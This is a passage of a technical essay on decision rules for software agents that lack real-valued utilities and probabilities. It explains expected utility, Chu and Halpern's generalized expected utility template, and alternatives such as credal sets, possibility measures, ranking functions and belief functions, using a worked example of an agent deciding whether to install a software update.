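# Designing decision rules for software agents without real-valued utilities and probabilities

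## What a standard expected-utility agent assumes

In decision theory, expected utility theory is the standard account of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. An agent that follows the theory assigns a probability to every event that bears on the choice and a real-valued utility to every possible outcome. For each option, it weights the utilities by their probabilities and adds up the results, then takes the option with the highest total. Philosophers, economists and mathematicians developed the theory over some three hundred years, mostly with human choosers in mind. Designers of software agents, programs that make decisions on someone's behalf, have since adopted it.

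The designer often lacks the numerical utilities and probabilities that a standard agent uses. Several probability distributions may fit a log of past events about equally well. A user may grade outcomes in words, rank only some of them, or refuse to trade one goal for any amount of another. The designer can make up the missing numbers or build a decision rule that doesn't need them. The choice depends on how the standard agent uses those numbers.

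### States, consequences and acts

The usual way to set up a decision problem comes from the statistician Leonard Savage, who published it in 1954. A *state* is one way the world may be, outside the agent's control, and exactly one state is true. An *event* is a set of states. A *consequence* is an outcome the agent may get. An *act* is a function that assigns a consequence to each state. A decision rule uses these, together with the agent's beliefs and tastes, to produce a *preference relation*, "at least as good as", between acts. The agent is indifferent between two acts if each is at least as good as the other, and the pair is unranked if neither is.

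Suppose an agent maintains a computer for its owner, and the vendor has released an update. The agent can install it now (N), test it first on a spare copy of the system (T), or wait for the owner to come back and decide (W). The three states are that the update is sound, has a minor fault, or has a serious fault. Installing now gives the best consequence if the update is sound and the worst if the fault is serious. Testing takes time but limits the damage. Waiting leaves the machine as it is, which has the same middling value in every state.

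The designer has to decide how finely to describe the consequences. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part I*, give the example of Alice, who owns a red umbrella and a blue one. If the only consequences are "getting wet" and "staying dry", carrying the red umbrella and carrying the blue one are the same function from states to consequences, and no rule that uses only that function can rank one above the other. Likewise, if the agent's owner minds a restart in the middle of her working day, the consequences have to include the restart, or the agent cannot take it into account.

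*Expected utility* is the sum, over outcomes, of probability times real-valued utility. With Pr for the agent's probability measure, u for its utility function and S for the set of states, the expected utility of an act a is

$$EU(a)=\sum_{s\in S}\Pr(s)\,u(a(s)).$$

Suppose the agent might hold either of two beliefs about the update. Belief A assigns probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to the states sound, minor fault and serious fault. Belief B assigns them 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The expected utility of installing now is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 7.8 under belief A, and 0.2 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 3.2 under belief B.

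| Act | Sound | Minor fault | Serious fault | Expected utility on A | Expected utility on B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N (install now) | 10 | 4 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.2 |
| T (test first) | 7 | 6 | 3 | 6.4 | 4.7 |
| W (wait for the owner) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

An agent with belief A installs the update. An agent with belief B waits. Testing comes second both times.

### What the classical theorems prove

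The usual defence for assuming that an agent has numerical utilities and probabilities, and should multiply and add them, rests on two theorems. Both start from preferences and derive the numbers.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took probabilities as given. Their agent compares lotteries, each of which yields various prizes with stated probabilities. They imposed four conditions on the agent's preferences. The agent ranks every pair of lotteries (completeness). If it ranks lottery A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it ranks A at least as high as C (transitivity). Any lottery ranked between two others is as good as some gamble between those two (continuity). Mixing the same further lottery into two lotteries, in the same proportion, doesn't change how the agent ranks them (independence). Preferences meet these conditions if and only if they match a ranking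 of lotteries by the expected value of some real-valued utility function.

Continuity allows the owner's preferences to be measured as well as ranked. If the best consequence in the update example has utility 10 and the worst has utility 0, the owner can fix the utility of waiting by naming the chance of the best, with the worst as the alternative, at which she would be indifferent between the gamble and waiting. If she names one half, waiting has utility 5. The utility of 7 for a sound update that the agent has tested first means that she would be indifferent between that consequence and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best and a 30 per cent chance of the worst. The end points 0 and 10 are arbitrary, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit put zero in different places and use degrees of different sizes. Utility is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying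 every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each changes no decision.

Savage derived probabilities from preferences between bets. One bet gives the owner the consequence she prefers if the update is sound and a worse one if it has a fault. A second bet swaps the two consequences. If she prefers the first bet, she considers the update more likely to be sound than faulty. Savage set out postulates for preferences among acts, including the sure-thing principle, under which the ranking of two acts does not depend on states in which they give the same consequence. He proved that preferences satisfying his postulates fit exactly one probability measure, together with a utility function that has the same freedom of scale as von Neumann and Morgenstern's.

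His result requires the chooser to have preferences over every function from states to consequences, including those that nobody could carry out. The update example has three states and seven distinct consequences (three from N, three from T and one from W), so there are 7³ = 343 acts, of which the agent can perform only three. One of the other 340 gives the owner an updated, fault-free machine in the state where the update has a serious fault. The objection to this requirement goes back to Luce and Suppes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* illustrates it with an act that brings total bliss to everyone even in states where a meteor has wiped out the human race.

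Both theorems are also limited as design tools because they derive numbers from preferences, while a designer has yet to specify the preferences and must derive them from whatever the agent knows about beliefs and tastes. The existence of a numerical description also does not show that the agent contains such numbers or needs them. Preferences that fit expected utility also fit other descriptions, in which the agent's degrees of belief violate the laws of probability and it maximizes something other than expected utility.

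### Four commitments and the reasons to drop them

A designer who adopts expected utility accepts a single probability measure, real-valued utilities, the use of multiplication and addition to combine them, and a complete ranking of the acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), in its entry on rivals to expected utility, lists only the first three, because a probability function, a utility function and a rule of aggregation already settle the ranking. This section lists the ranking separately because it can be incomplete even when every input is numerical. An agent might hold beliefs A and B together and rank one act above another only when it does better on both. Installing beats waiting on A but loses to it on B, so the agent leaves the pair unranked, even though every figure in the table is a real number.

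Chu and Halpern, writing with software designers in mind, argue on practical grounds that a set of probability measures may model the information a system can obtain better than a single measure does. The agent in the example might have the vendor's release history, which supports belief A, and a few reports from machines with the same hardware, which support belief B, but no basis for weighting one source against the other. Philosophers make a similar point with three tennis matches. A bettor knows that the players in the first match are evenly matched, knows nothing about the players in the second, and knows that one player in the third is far better but not which. Her information favors neither player in any match, so a single measure gives each player a probability of one half in all three, whether she has a great deal of evidence or none. Yet it seems reasonable for her to bet on the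 first match and decline the others.

The issue also arises for AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that learns from rewards. AIXI weighs hypotheses about its whole future, but some of them predict only the beginning of that future. Researchers have sometimes interpreted the missing probability as a chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that it is equally natural to interpret it as total ignorance, which makes the agent's beliefs imprecise probabilities. They compute expected utility from these beliefs with the Choquet integral, a form of averaging that does not need the weights of separate events to add up, and recover AIXI's standard value function as a special case.

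A standard expected-utility agent needs real-valued utilities, but Chu and Halpern note that a user may describe her tastes with words like "terrific" and "terrible". These words rank outcomes, but expected utility also depends on how much better one outcome is than another. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's umbrella example, the chance of rain is 0.6, and the utilities are 5 for staying dry but carrying the umbrella, 0 for getting wet, and 10 for staying dry without it. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5, and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are changed to 4, 2 and 8, the order stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. The order alone therefore doesn't determine whether the agent should take the umbrella. Real-valued utilities also rule out absolute priorities. Suppose a user's rule is that no convenience justifies any risk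 to her files. No finite penalty for losing them can express this rule, because when the probability of loss is small enough, the expected penalty is less than the value of the convenience.

Expected utility requires multiplication and addition, which are undefined for inputs such as "unlikely" and "bad". It also faces objections when the inputs are numbers. One traditional argument for it is that over many independent trials the average result almost certainly comes close to the expected value. That argument does not apply if a company runs the same agent on a thousand machines and all of them receive the same faulty update, because the trials are not independent and the losses occur together. People also choose in ways that expected utility cannot match. In a problem devised by Maurice Allais, many prefer a certain $100 million to a lottery with a 10 per cent chance of $500 million, an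 89 per cent chance of $100 million and a 1 per cent chance of nothing. The same people prefer a 10 per cent chance of $500 million to an 11 per cent chance of $100 million. Under expected utility, both choices depend on whether 0.11 u($100m) exceeds 0.10 u($500m) + 0.01 u($0), and these preferences require the inequality to be true for the first choice and false for the second. Savage responded that such preferences are irrational. A designer who disagrees and wants the agent to respect them cannot do so by adjusting the utilities of the sums of money.

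The complete ranking fails when a user has more than one kind of value and no rate of exchange between them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) describes an assistant for customer refunds in which every consequence pairs a sum of money with a record of whether the case met the company's return policy. To rank all such pairs, someone must decide how many euros a breach of policy is worth, and often nobody has. An agent that fills such gaps itself may reliably steer people towards some outcomes before they have formed any preference about them, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) give as a practical reason for leaving the gaps open in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*.

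### The reply that one can always supply numbers

Defenders of the standard agent can argue that it has to do something, and that whatever it does amounts to a ranking. Steele and Stefánsson, in *Decision Theory*, trace the disagreement to the meaning of preference. If preferring an option simply means choosing it, an agent that must choose automatically has complete preferences. If it means judging that option better than another, an agent can choose without having a preference. The judgement matters to a designer because the agent is supposed to act on its owner's view of what is better, and a choice that the designer's code makes for the owner is no evidence of that view.

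In a more careful defence, preferences may have gaps as long as someone could fill them consistently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Jane, an electrician who has never thought much about becoming a singer or an astronaut and prefers neither to the other. Adding preferences to the ones she has, without removing any, can turn her into an expected-utility maximizer. But there are many ways to do this, and they result in different rankings of singer and astronaut, so a designer who picks one is giving Jane a preference she doesn't have. The existence of a fitting utility function also shows little. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that one can describe almost any behaviour as maximizing some utility function, even that of an "agent" that does nothing. They concede that numerical utilities are useful because they are compact. A short formula gives guidance in situations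 that no list of past comparisons covers, and a replacement has to offer something similar.

The update example shows what is lost when a designer supplies numbers anyway. The natural compromise between beliefs A and B is to average them, which gives probabilities of 0.45, 0.25 and 0.30. Installing then has an expected utility of 5.5, testing 5.55 and waiting 5, so the agent tests, although testing is not the best act on either of the original beliefs. The margin is 0.05, and if belief A gets 52 per cent of the weight instead of 50, the agent installs. Nothing in the evidence favours one weight over the other, yet the program's output is equally definite either way. The choice is also sensitive to the utilities. On belief A, installing is best only while the utility of a serious fault after immediate installation stays above −14; below that, testing is best. An owner who called this outcome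 "terrible" has not specified whether its utility is above or below −14.

Requiring a single number for each option can also mislead an agent that learns utilities from people. Developers commonly train language models by showing a person two answers and requiring her to pick one. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if the two are incomparable to her, she will look irrational to the machine, because she may pick at random and so reverse herself when shown the same pair on different days. A learner that fits a single utility function with some random error will wrongly treat an even split in her choices as a near-tie. A small bonus would break a tie, but Jane still has no preference between singing and space travel when offered an extra $100 to become a singer. This mistake also affects human control of the machine. In the model that Benavoli and colleagues study, the machine can act, do nothing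 or defer to a human who may switch it off. It always defers to a fully rational human, but it will keep deferring to one who makes errors only if it represents its own uncertainty about what she wants.

Invented numbers do no harm when every plausible figure leads to the same act, and a careful analyst will vary the figures to check this. But an agent that has to run that check itself, on decisions its designer never saw, must store the whole range of figures and have a rule for choosing when they lead to different acts. Such an agent is no longer a standard expected-utility agent, and its designer needs a more general formula, such as the one Chu and Halpern call generalized expected utility.

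## A general template for decision rules

Chu and Halpern offer generalized expected utility (GEU) as a template that a designer fills in to obtain a particular decision rule. As in ordinary expected utility, an agent weights the utility of each outcome by its plausibility and combines the results into one value for each act. But the plausibilities, utilities and values need not be numbers, and the designer chooses the operations that replace multiplication and addition.

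### Scales and operations

The template has three scales. The plausibility scale P holds degrees of belief. Some degrees may be incomparable, but P must have a lowest degree, ⊥, and a highest, ⊤. A *plausibility measure* Pl assigns a degree to each event. It assigns ⊥ to the impossible event, ⊤ to the certain one, and to every event a degree at least as high as that of any of its subsets. The utility scale U holds grades for consequences, and the value scale V holds the values of acts. U and V each have a relation "at least as high as", and Chu and Halpern require only that every element be at least as high as itself. They omit transitivity because people's preferences sometimes violate it in experiments.

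Two operations connect the scales. The operation ⊗ combines a plausibility and a utility into a value, as multiplication does in the standard formula, and ⊕ combines two values into a third, as addition does. The difference between U and V is easy to overlook in expected utility, which uses the real numbers for both. It matters when the inputs are words. A designer can't multiply "unlikely" by "terrible" but can stipulate that together they give "a slight worry", which is neither a degree of belief nor a grade for a consequence.

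The three scales and two operations form an *expectation domain* if they meet four requirements, for all values x, y and z and every utility u:

- E1: ⊕ is associative, so (x ⊕ y) ⊕ z is the same value as x ⊕ (y ⊕ z).
- E2: ⊕ is commutative, so swapping the two values it joins makes no difference.
- E3: joining the highest plausibility to a utility returns that utility, so ⊤ ⊗ u is u.
- E4: U is part of V, and the order on V ranks any two utilities as the order on U does.

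E1 and E2 let a program combine an act's possible outcomes in any order and grouping. Without them, the act's value could depend on how its outcomes were listed. Under E3, a certain outcome is worth its own utility. E3 equates a value returned by ⊗ with a utility u, so it makes sense only given E4. Together, E3 and E4 ensure that an agent choosing between two sure outcomes ranks them by their utilities.

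To evaluate an act a, the agent takes each utility x that the act can yield, finds the plausibility of the event in which it yields x, and joins the two with ⊗. It then combines the results with ⊕:

$$\mathrm{GEU}(a)=\bigoplus_{x}\ \mathrm{Pl}(\{s : u(a(s))=x\})\otimes x.$$

Act a is at least as good as act b if GEU(a) is at least as high as GEU(b) in the order on V. Chu and Halpern consider only acts with finitely many possible consequences, so the formula always has finitely many terms.

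Ordinary expected utility is the case in which U and V are the real numbers, P is the interval from 0 to 1, ⊗ is multiplication, ⊕ is addition and Pl is a probability measure. Under belief A, that the update is probably sound, the formula again gives installing now a value of 7.8.

### Additivity

The usual formula for expected utility has one term for each state, whereas the GEU formula has one term for each utility that the act can yield. With probabilities, the two formulas give the same result. Waiting for the owner has utility 5 in every state, so the GEU formula has the single term ⊤ ⊗ 5, which equals 5. Summing over the states with belief A gives 3.5 + 1 + 0.5, which is also 5.

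Other measures of belief can break this agreement. Under a possibility measure, an event is as plausible as the most plausible state in it. Suppose the agent gives possibility 1 to a sound update, 0.5 to a minor fault and 0.2 to a serious one, and the designer keeps multiplication and addition. Going state by state then values waiting at 5 + 2.5 + 1 = 8.5, although waiting yields 5 in every state. Chu and Halpern call a decision problem *additive* if splitting an event never changes a value in this way. For every consequence c and all non-empty events X and Y that have no state in common, an additive problem satisfies

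$$\mathrm{Pl}(X\cup Y)\otimes u(c)=(\mathrm{Pl}(X)\otimes u(c))\oplus(\mathrm{Pl}(Y)\otimes u(c)).$$

In probability theory, additivity is a property of the measure alone. Here the equation also involves the utility function and both operations, and changing any of them can change whether it holds. The possibility measure above satisfies it if ⊕ takes the larger of two values instead of their sum, because the largest of 5, 2.5 and 1 is 5. But if waiting had utility −5, the equation would fail again, because the largest of −5, −2.5 and −1 is −1, while ⊤ ⊗ −5 is −5. A designer who wants a program to loop over the states therefore has to check the whole decision problem, not just the belief component.

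### The order on values

GEU can handle the two beliefs about the update without averaging them. In an example from Chu and Halpern, the plausibility of an event is a pair of probabilities, one from each measure. The event that the update is sound has plausibility (0.7, 0.2), a minor fault has (0.2, 0.3) and a serious fault has (0.1, 0.5). One pair ranks at least as high as another when both its numbers are at least as high, so no two of these events can be ranked against each other. Utilities are real numbers, and values are pairs of real numbers. ⊗ multiplies both probabilities by the utility, and ⊕ adds pairs place by place. To meet E4, the utility 5 counts as the pair (5, 5).

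Installing now has the value

$$(0.7,0.2)\otimes 10\ \oplus\ (0.2,0.3)\otimes 4\ \oplus\ (0.1,0.5)\otimes 0=(7,2)\oplus(0.8,1.2)\oplus(0,0)=(7.8,3.2).$$

Each act's value is a pair that lists its expected utility on belief A and then on belief B. Testing first has the value (6.4, 4.7), and waiting has (5, 5).

The designer must still choose an order on these pairs. Chu and Halpern consider two. The first ranks one act above another only if it does at least as well on both measures and better on one, which leaves all three acts unranked. The second is maxmin expected utility, which ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a set of probability measures. Here it compares the lower number in each pair and selects waiting. Comparing the higher numbers or the averages would also satisfy E1 to E4, and each of these orders selects a different act.

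| Order on V | Install now | Test first | Wait | Best act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both places | (7.8, 3.2) | (6.4, 4.7) | (5, 5) | none ranked |
| Lower number | 3.2 | 4.7 | 5 | wait |
| Higher number | 7.8 | 6.4 | 5 | install now |
| Average | 5.5 | 5.55 | 5 | test first |

Every row uses the same beliefs, utilities and two operations, so only the order on V determines whether the agent installs, tests, waits or has no ranking to act on. The order deserves as much thought as the operations because it determines what the agent does when its sources of evidence disagree. The same construction works for any number of measures.

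### Every preference relation fits

These choices give enough freedom that every preference relation on any set of acts has a GEU representation (Chu and Halpern, Theorem 3.1). That is, some expectation domain, plausibility measure and utility function together rank act a at least as high as act b exactly when the preference relation does.

The proof constructs a domain in which each act is its own value. Since an act is a function, one can write it as a set of pairs, each made up of a state and a consequence. If installing now leads to consequences c₁, c₂ and c₃ in the three states, the act is the set {(sound, c₁), (minor, c₂), (serious, c₃)}. The construction has these parts:

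- The utility of each consequence is the consequence itself.
- The plausibility of each event is the event itself, and one event is at least as plausible as another if it contains the other.
- The values are all sets of state–consequence pairs.
- X ⊗ c is the set of pairs (s, c) for every state s in the event X.
- x ⊕ y is the union of the sets x and y.
- Each value is at least as high as itself. Otherwise, the order on V ranks two values only if both are acts open to the agent, and it ranks them as the preference relation does.

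Union satisfies E1 and E2. For E3 and E4, we identify each consequence c with the act that yields c in every state. The certain event contains every state, so ⊤ ⊗ c is that act, and the order on U is the order on V restricted to such acts. For installing now, the formula gives the three terms {(sound, c₁)}, {(minor, c₂)} and {(serious, c₃)}, whose union is the original act. Likewise, for any act, ⊗ produces its pieces and ⊕ puts them back together. Comparing the values of two acts is therefore the same as comparing the acts, and the order on V was defined to match the preference relation on acts, which completes the proof.

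The theorem covers preferences that nobody would want an agent to have. Suppose an agent prefers installing to testing, testing to waiting, and waiting to installing. The designer can represent it by entering those three rankings into the order on V. The theorem also does not determine what the agent believes. Savage's postulates determine a single probability measure only if the agent multiplies and adds real numbers. If other domains are allowed, even an agent that satisfies all his postulates has several representations, including the one with sets of pairs.

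Chu and Halpern examine three requirements that make the operations behave more like arithmetic, but even together these do not exclude strange preferences. The first is that the domain is *monotonic*, meaning that adding the same value to two others preserves their order. If y is at least as high as x, then y ⊕ z is at least as high as x ⊕ z. The second is that the decision problem is additive. The third is that ⊥ ⊗ u is an identity for ⊕, so adding an outcome with the lowest plausibility changes nothing, like adding zero in arithmetic. Their Corollary 3.2 shows that every preference relation has a representation that meets all three requirements at once.

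The construction with sets of pairs already meets two of them. It is additive, because splitting an event and taking the union of the parts restores the original set, and it has an identity, the empty set. To make it monotonic, Chu and Halpern extend the order on V. Whenever act b is at least as good as act a, they also rank b ∪ z at least as high as a ∪ z for every set of pairs z. These extra rankings cannot change the agent's preferences, because they never create a new comparison between two acts. An act has exactly one consequence for each state, so adding any new pair to it produces something that is not an act.

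Checking all three properties therefore doesn't guarantee that an agent's preferences are free of cycles. Monotonicity does rule out some preferences if every value also has an inverse under ⊕, as every real number has its negative. In an additive problem, one can then subtract whatever two acts have in common, which commits the agent to the sure-thing principle. The pairs of expected utilities in the update example have inverses, so monotonicity rules out ordering them by the lower number. In that order, (1, 1) ranks above (0, 10), but adding (10, 0) to both gives (11, 1) and (10, 10), which reverses the ranking.

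Theorem 3.1 constructs a new order on V for each preference relation, but Chu and Halpern's Theorem 3.3 shows that this is unnecessary. Given the states, consequences and available acts, the designer can fix one expectation domain and one plausibility measure in advance and represent every preference relation by changing only the utility function. The proof tags the utility of each consequence with the agent's entire preference relation. The operations ⊗ and ⊕ preserve this tag, and the order on V compares two acts by looking them up in the tagged preference relation.

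The theorem is correct, but it doesn't use "utility" in the ordinary sense. Two agents, one convinced that the update is sound and the other that it is faulty, have the same plausibility measure in this domain. They differ only in their utility functions, which include what we would normally call their beliefs.

Representation does fail in one kind of case, when the preference relation distinguishes between acts that have the same consequences in every state. If Alice prefers her red umbrella to her blue one but the listed consequences mention only whether she gets wet, no GEU representation can express her preference, whatever operations are used. In Theorem 3.1, each act is a function from states to consequences, but a program usually identifies acts by name. For named acts, the theorem needs the extra condition that the preference relation treats acts with the same consequences in every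 state alike.

### Whether a template that fits everything is useful

Chu and Halpern anticipate the complaint that GEU is too general to offer any guidelines for making decisions, and they call this "a feature, not a bug". They want a framework for expressing and studying decision rules that does not rule out any preferences at the outset, even incomplete or intransitive ones. They introduce constraints afterwards, showing, for instance, which conditions on the operations and the order correspond to each of Savage's postulates.

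This generality would be a serious defect in a theory meant to describe how people behave. *Could It Have Fit Anything?* (2026) says that economic models are useful because they rule out patterns in the data. Economists have recently begun to measure this property, called restrictiveness, by fitting a model to artificial data and recording its average error. *Model Complexity and Restrictiveness* (2026) describes a completely unrestrictive model as one that always fits the artificial data with no error. GEU with a free choice of domain is such a model if the artificial data are preference relations on acts, so finding that someone's choices fit GEU would not be evidence for anything.

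The designer of an agent, by contrast, is specifying behaviour, not testing a hypothesis. A general-purpose programming language can express any program, and nobody considers that a flaw. To that extent, Chu and Halpern's reply succeeds. But all the guidance must then come from constraints that the designer adds later, and Corollary 3.2 shows that some natural-looking constraints provide none.

The objection matters again if the agent has to learn its owner's preferences from her choices. *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data* (2019) warns that when the class of possible preferences is very rich, a learner may mistake noise in the data for part of the person's true preference. One measure of richness is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of two-way choices for which the class allows every possible pattern of answers. If the dimension is finite, there are uniform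 bounds on how fast the learner's estimate approaches the truth. Expected utility and the rule based on the Choquet integral both have finite VC dimension.

The unrestricted template allows any pattern of answers to any set of comparisons. In the update example, the 343 possible acts make 58,653 pairs. Even if the owner had compared all but one of these pairs, an agent that knew only that her preferences had some GEU representation would have no basis for predicting her last answer. A learning agent needs a much narrower template, so its designer has to fix most of the expectation domain before learning begins.

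### Size and computation

Theorem 3.1 starts with a given preference relation and finds beliefs, tastes and operations to match. A designer instead needs a decision rule, which takes whatever beliefs and tastes the agent has and returns a preference relation. Chu and Halpern, in *Great Expectations. Part II*, stress that representing a preference relation is not the same as representing a rule, and prove separate theorems about which rules GEU can represent. By Theorem 3.1, adopting the template will not exclude the preferences the designer wants if her description of consequences is fine enough, but the theorem doesn't identify those preferences.

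With this template, a programmer can write the GEU formula once and supply the scales, operations and order as parameters. The programmer can then switch the update agent from maxmin expected utility to the more cautious practice of leaving acts unranked by replacing one comparison function. The code that stores the probabilities and computes the pairs stays the same.

Whether such a program is small enough to be practical depends on the domain. Chu and Halpern expect the representation to be compact in many cases of interest, because the natural choices of ⊕, ⊗ and the order on V usually have short descriptions, but add that this is "clearly not the case for all possible choices". With pairs of probabilities, the agent in the update example stores six probabilities, seven utilities and a few lines of code, and can then compare any two of the 343 acts. For the same example, the domain from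 the proof of Theorem 3.1 has over two million possible values, and its order is a table that records, for each of 117,306 ordered pairs of different acts, whether the first is at least as good as the second.

There are 2^117,306 ways to fill in that table, more than there are short descriptions, so most preference relations have no short description, whatever the notation. The table also grows quickly. If the agent looks after a thousand machines and can install, test or wait on each, it has 3^1,000 combined acts, and no computer could store a ranking of them pair by pair. A compact agent can therefore have only preferences with some regular structure.

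Even with a short description, the formula may take too long to compute. Thirty yes-or-no facts about a machine produce over a billion possible states. *An Algebraic Graphical Model for Decision with Uncertainties, Feasibilities, and Utilities* (2011) adapts the structures of Friedman, Chu and Halpern to such problems. It uses independence between facts to split the agent's information into local functions, each involving only some of the variables. General algorithms, including one that eliminates the variables one at a time, then work on these functions for many kinds of belief and utility.

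Elimination saves work with ordinary numbers because ab + ac = a(b + c), so a program can factor out a shared term and multiply once. E1 to E4 do not guarantee a counterpart of this distributive law. The expression p ⊗ (x ⊕ y) may be undefined, because ⊗ accepts only a plausibility and a utility, and x ⊕ y may lie outside U. The template also has no operation for multiplying two plausibilities, which a program needs to combine beliefs about independent facts. Chu and Halpern observe that the distributive law holds in many examples of interest where it makes sense, including their domain of paired probabilities. For a domain with verbal grades, the designer has to choose the operations so that the law holds, or find another way to avoid going through every state.

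## Choosing how the agent represents beliefs and tastes

To fill in the GEU template, a designer starts by choosing the scales for plausibilities and utilities. The plausibility scale has to represent what the agent learns about the update, and the utility scale has to represent what it learns about its owner's tastes. Each scale has to be fine enough to keep this information, but not so fine that the designer has to make up details the agent hasn't learned.

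### What a plausibility measure must support

The definition of a plausibility measure imposes very few requirements, and Friedman and Halpern (2013), in *Plausibility Measures*, know of no systematic approach to uncertainty that falls outside it. They keep the definition weak so that a designer can add structure where a task needs it and see what assumptions each addition introduces.

It also helps if the measure is *decomposable*, meaning that the plausibilities of two disjoint events determine the plausibility of their union, as happens when probabilities are added. The agent can then store one value for each state and compute the plausibilities of other events from those values.

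The agent also needs a rule for *conditioning*, which changes the measure when the agent learns that some event is true. States outside the event drop to the lowest plausibility, and Friedman and Halpern require events inside it to keep their order. Suppose the vendor admits that the update has a fault but doesn't reveal how serious it is. If the agent considered a minor fault more plausible than a serious one before the admission, it should still consider it more plausible afterward. The common representations all satisfy this requirement in some form, but they differ a good deal in how else they change the measure.

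### Sets of probabilities

Statisticians call an agent's set of probability measures a *credal set*. *Truthful Elicitation of Imprecise Forecasts* (2025) defines it as any subset of the probability distributions over the possible outcomes. The agent with beliefs A and B has a credal set with two members. The lowest and highest probabilities in the set are 0.2 and 0.7 for a sound update, 0.2 and 0.3 for a minor fault, and 0.1 and 0.5 for a serious fault.

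These intervals carry less information than the set. For example, the probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 each lie within their intervals, yet no mixture of A and B produces them. A designer should keep the measures if they come from distinct sources, such as two data sets or two statistical models that fit about equally well. Intervals are enough if an expert has given only a range for each state.

The usual way to revise a credal set is to apply Bayes' rule to every member, which statisticians call the generalized Bayes rule. After the vendor's admission, the probability of a serious fault is 0.1/0.3 ≈ 0.33 on belief A and 0.5/0.8 ≈ 0.63 on belief B, a higher and narrower range than before.

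A credal set represents ignorance by its width. If the agent knows that a coin is fair, every measure in its set gives heads a probability of one half. If it knows nothing about the coin, its set contains measures that give heads every probability from 0 to 1. But Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show that the generalized Bayes rule never narrows a range of 0 to 1, however strong the data, because the set always contains some measures so extreme that the data hardly change them. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) calls this failure to learn belief inertia. To prevent it, the designer has to leave out the most extreme measures from the start, which is a substantive assumption about the world.

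### Possibility measures and ranking functions

Users often describe likelihood with an ordered set of words. A possibility measure suits these descriptions because it needs only one degree for each state. With the earlier degrees of 1, 0.5 and 0.2 for the three states, the possibility that the update has some fault is 0.5. To represent complete ignorance, the agent gives every state a possibility of 1.

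Each event also has a *necessity*, which is 1 minus the possibility that the event is false. The necessity of a sound update is 0.5 here. Under complete ignorance, every uncertain event has possibility 1 and necessity 0, so the agent can distinguish an event that nothing rules out from one that everything supports.

Friedman and Halpern describe two ways to condition a possibility measure. The simpler one raises the most possible remaining states to 1 and leaves the others alone. After the vendor's admission, a minor fault has possibility 1 and a serious fault still has 0.2. This method needs only an ordering, but it makes independence asymmetric. Learning that there is a fault doesn't change the possibility of a serious fault, so by the usual definition a serious fault is independent of there being a fault. Yet learning that the fault is serious raises the possibility of a fault from 0.5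 to 1. The other method divides by the possibility of what the agent has learned, which raises a serious fault to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and makes independence symmetric. But division requires numerical degrees, so it doesn't work with words such as "quite possible". Weng's (2012) *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility* accordingly lists qualitative possibility, which combines degrees by taking the minimum, separately from quantitative possibility, which multiplies them.

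A *ranking function*, introduced by the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, measures surprise in whole numbers. Rank 0 means unsurprising, higher ranks mean more surprising, and an impossible event has infinite rank. An event has the rank of its least surprising state. The agent might give a sound update rank 0, a minor fault rank 1 and a serious fault rank 3. To condition, it subtracts the rank of what it has learned from the rank of each state that is still possible. The vendor's admission has rank 1, so a minor fault falls to rank 0 and a serious fault to rank 2. The agent can handle repeated news by subtracting again.

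*Conditional Plausibility Measures and Bayesian Networks* (2014) explains that rank k can be read as a probability of about ε to the power k, where ε is a small fixed number. If ε is one tenth, a minor fault happens about once in ten updates and a serious fault about once in a thousand. Ranks therefore suit an engineer who knows the orders of magnitude of different failures. They are no use for belief B, whose three probabilities are within a factor of 2.5 of one another.

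Both representations need only one value per state, but neither is suitable for an agent whose main danger is an accumulation of small risks. If a thousand different faults each have rank 3, the event that at least one of them occurs still has rank 3, although with ε at one tenth an agent should expect at least one fault fairly often. Possibility measures behave the same way.

### Belief functions

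Testimony sometimes supports a group of states without favouring any member of it. For example, a forum user may write that the update "caused problems" without saying how serious they were. A Dempster–Shafer *belief function* represents such evidence by spreading a total weight of 1 over sets of states. The agent might put 0.6 on the set {sound} because of the vendor's release history and 0.3 on {minor, serious} because of the forum report. The remaining 0.1 goes on the set of all three states, where an agent that knows nothing would put all its weight.

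The belief in an event is the total weight on sets contained in it, and its upper bound is the total weight on sets that overlap it. A sound update has belief 0.6 and upper bound 0.7. Minor and serious faults each have belief 0 and upper bound 0.4, while the event that there is some fault has belief 0.3. So two events with zero belief can have a union with positive belief. Friedman and Halpern use this kind of case to prove that belief functions are not decomposable in general. An agent can't recover the belief function from values for single states, and in the worst case it must store a weight for every non-empty set of states. There are seven such sets for three states and over a million for twenty. The representation is small enough to use when testimony supports only a few sets.

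Dempster proposed a conditioning rule that replaces each weighted set with its overlap with the new evidence, drops the sets with no overlap and rescales the remaining weights. When the vendor admits to a fault, all the weight moves to {minor, serious}. The agent's belief in a serious fault is then 0 and its upper bound is 1, which is reasonable because neither of its sources distinguished between the two faults. Belief functions have trouble with conditional knowledge, such as "on this hardware, about six updates in ten fail". Gong and Meng cite the computer scientist Judea Pearl's observation that belief functions often cannot represent such knowledge.

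### Bare comparisons of likelihood

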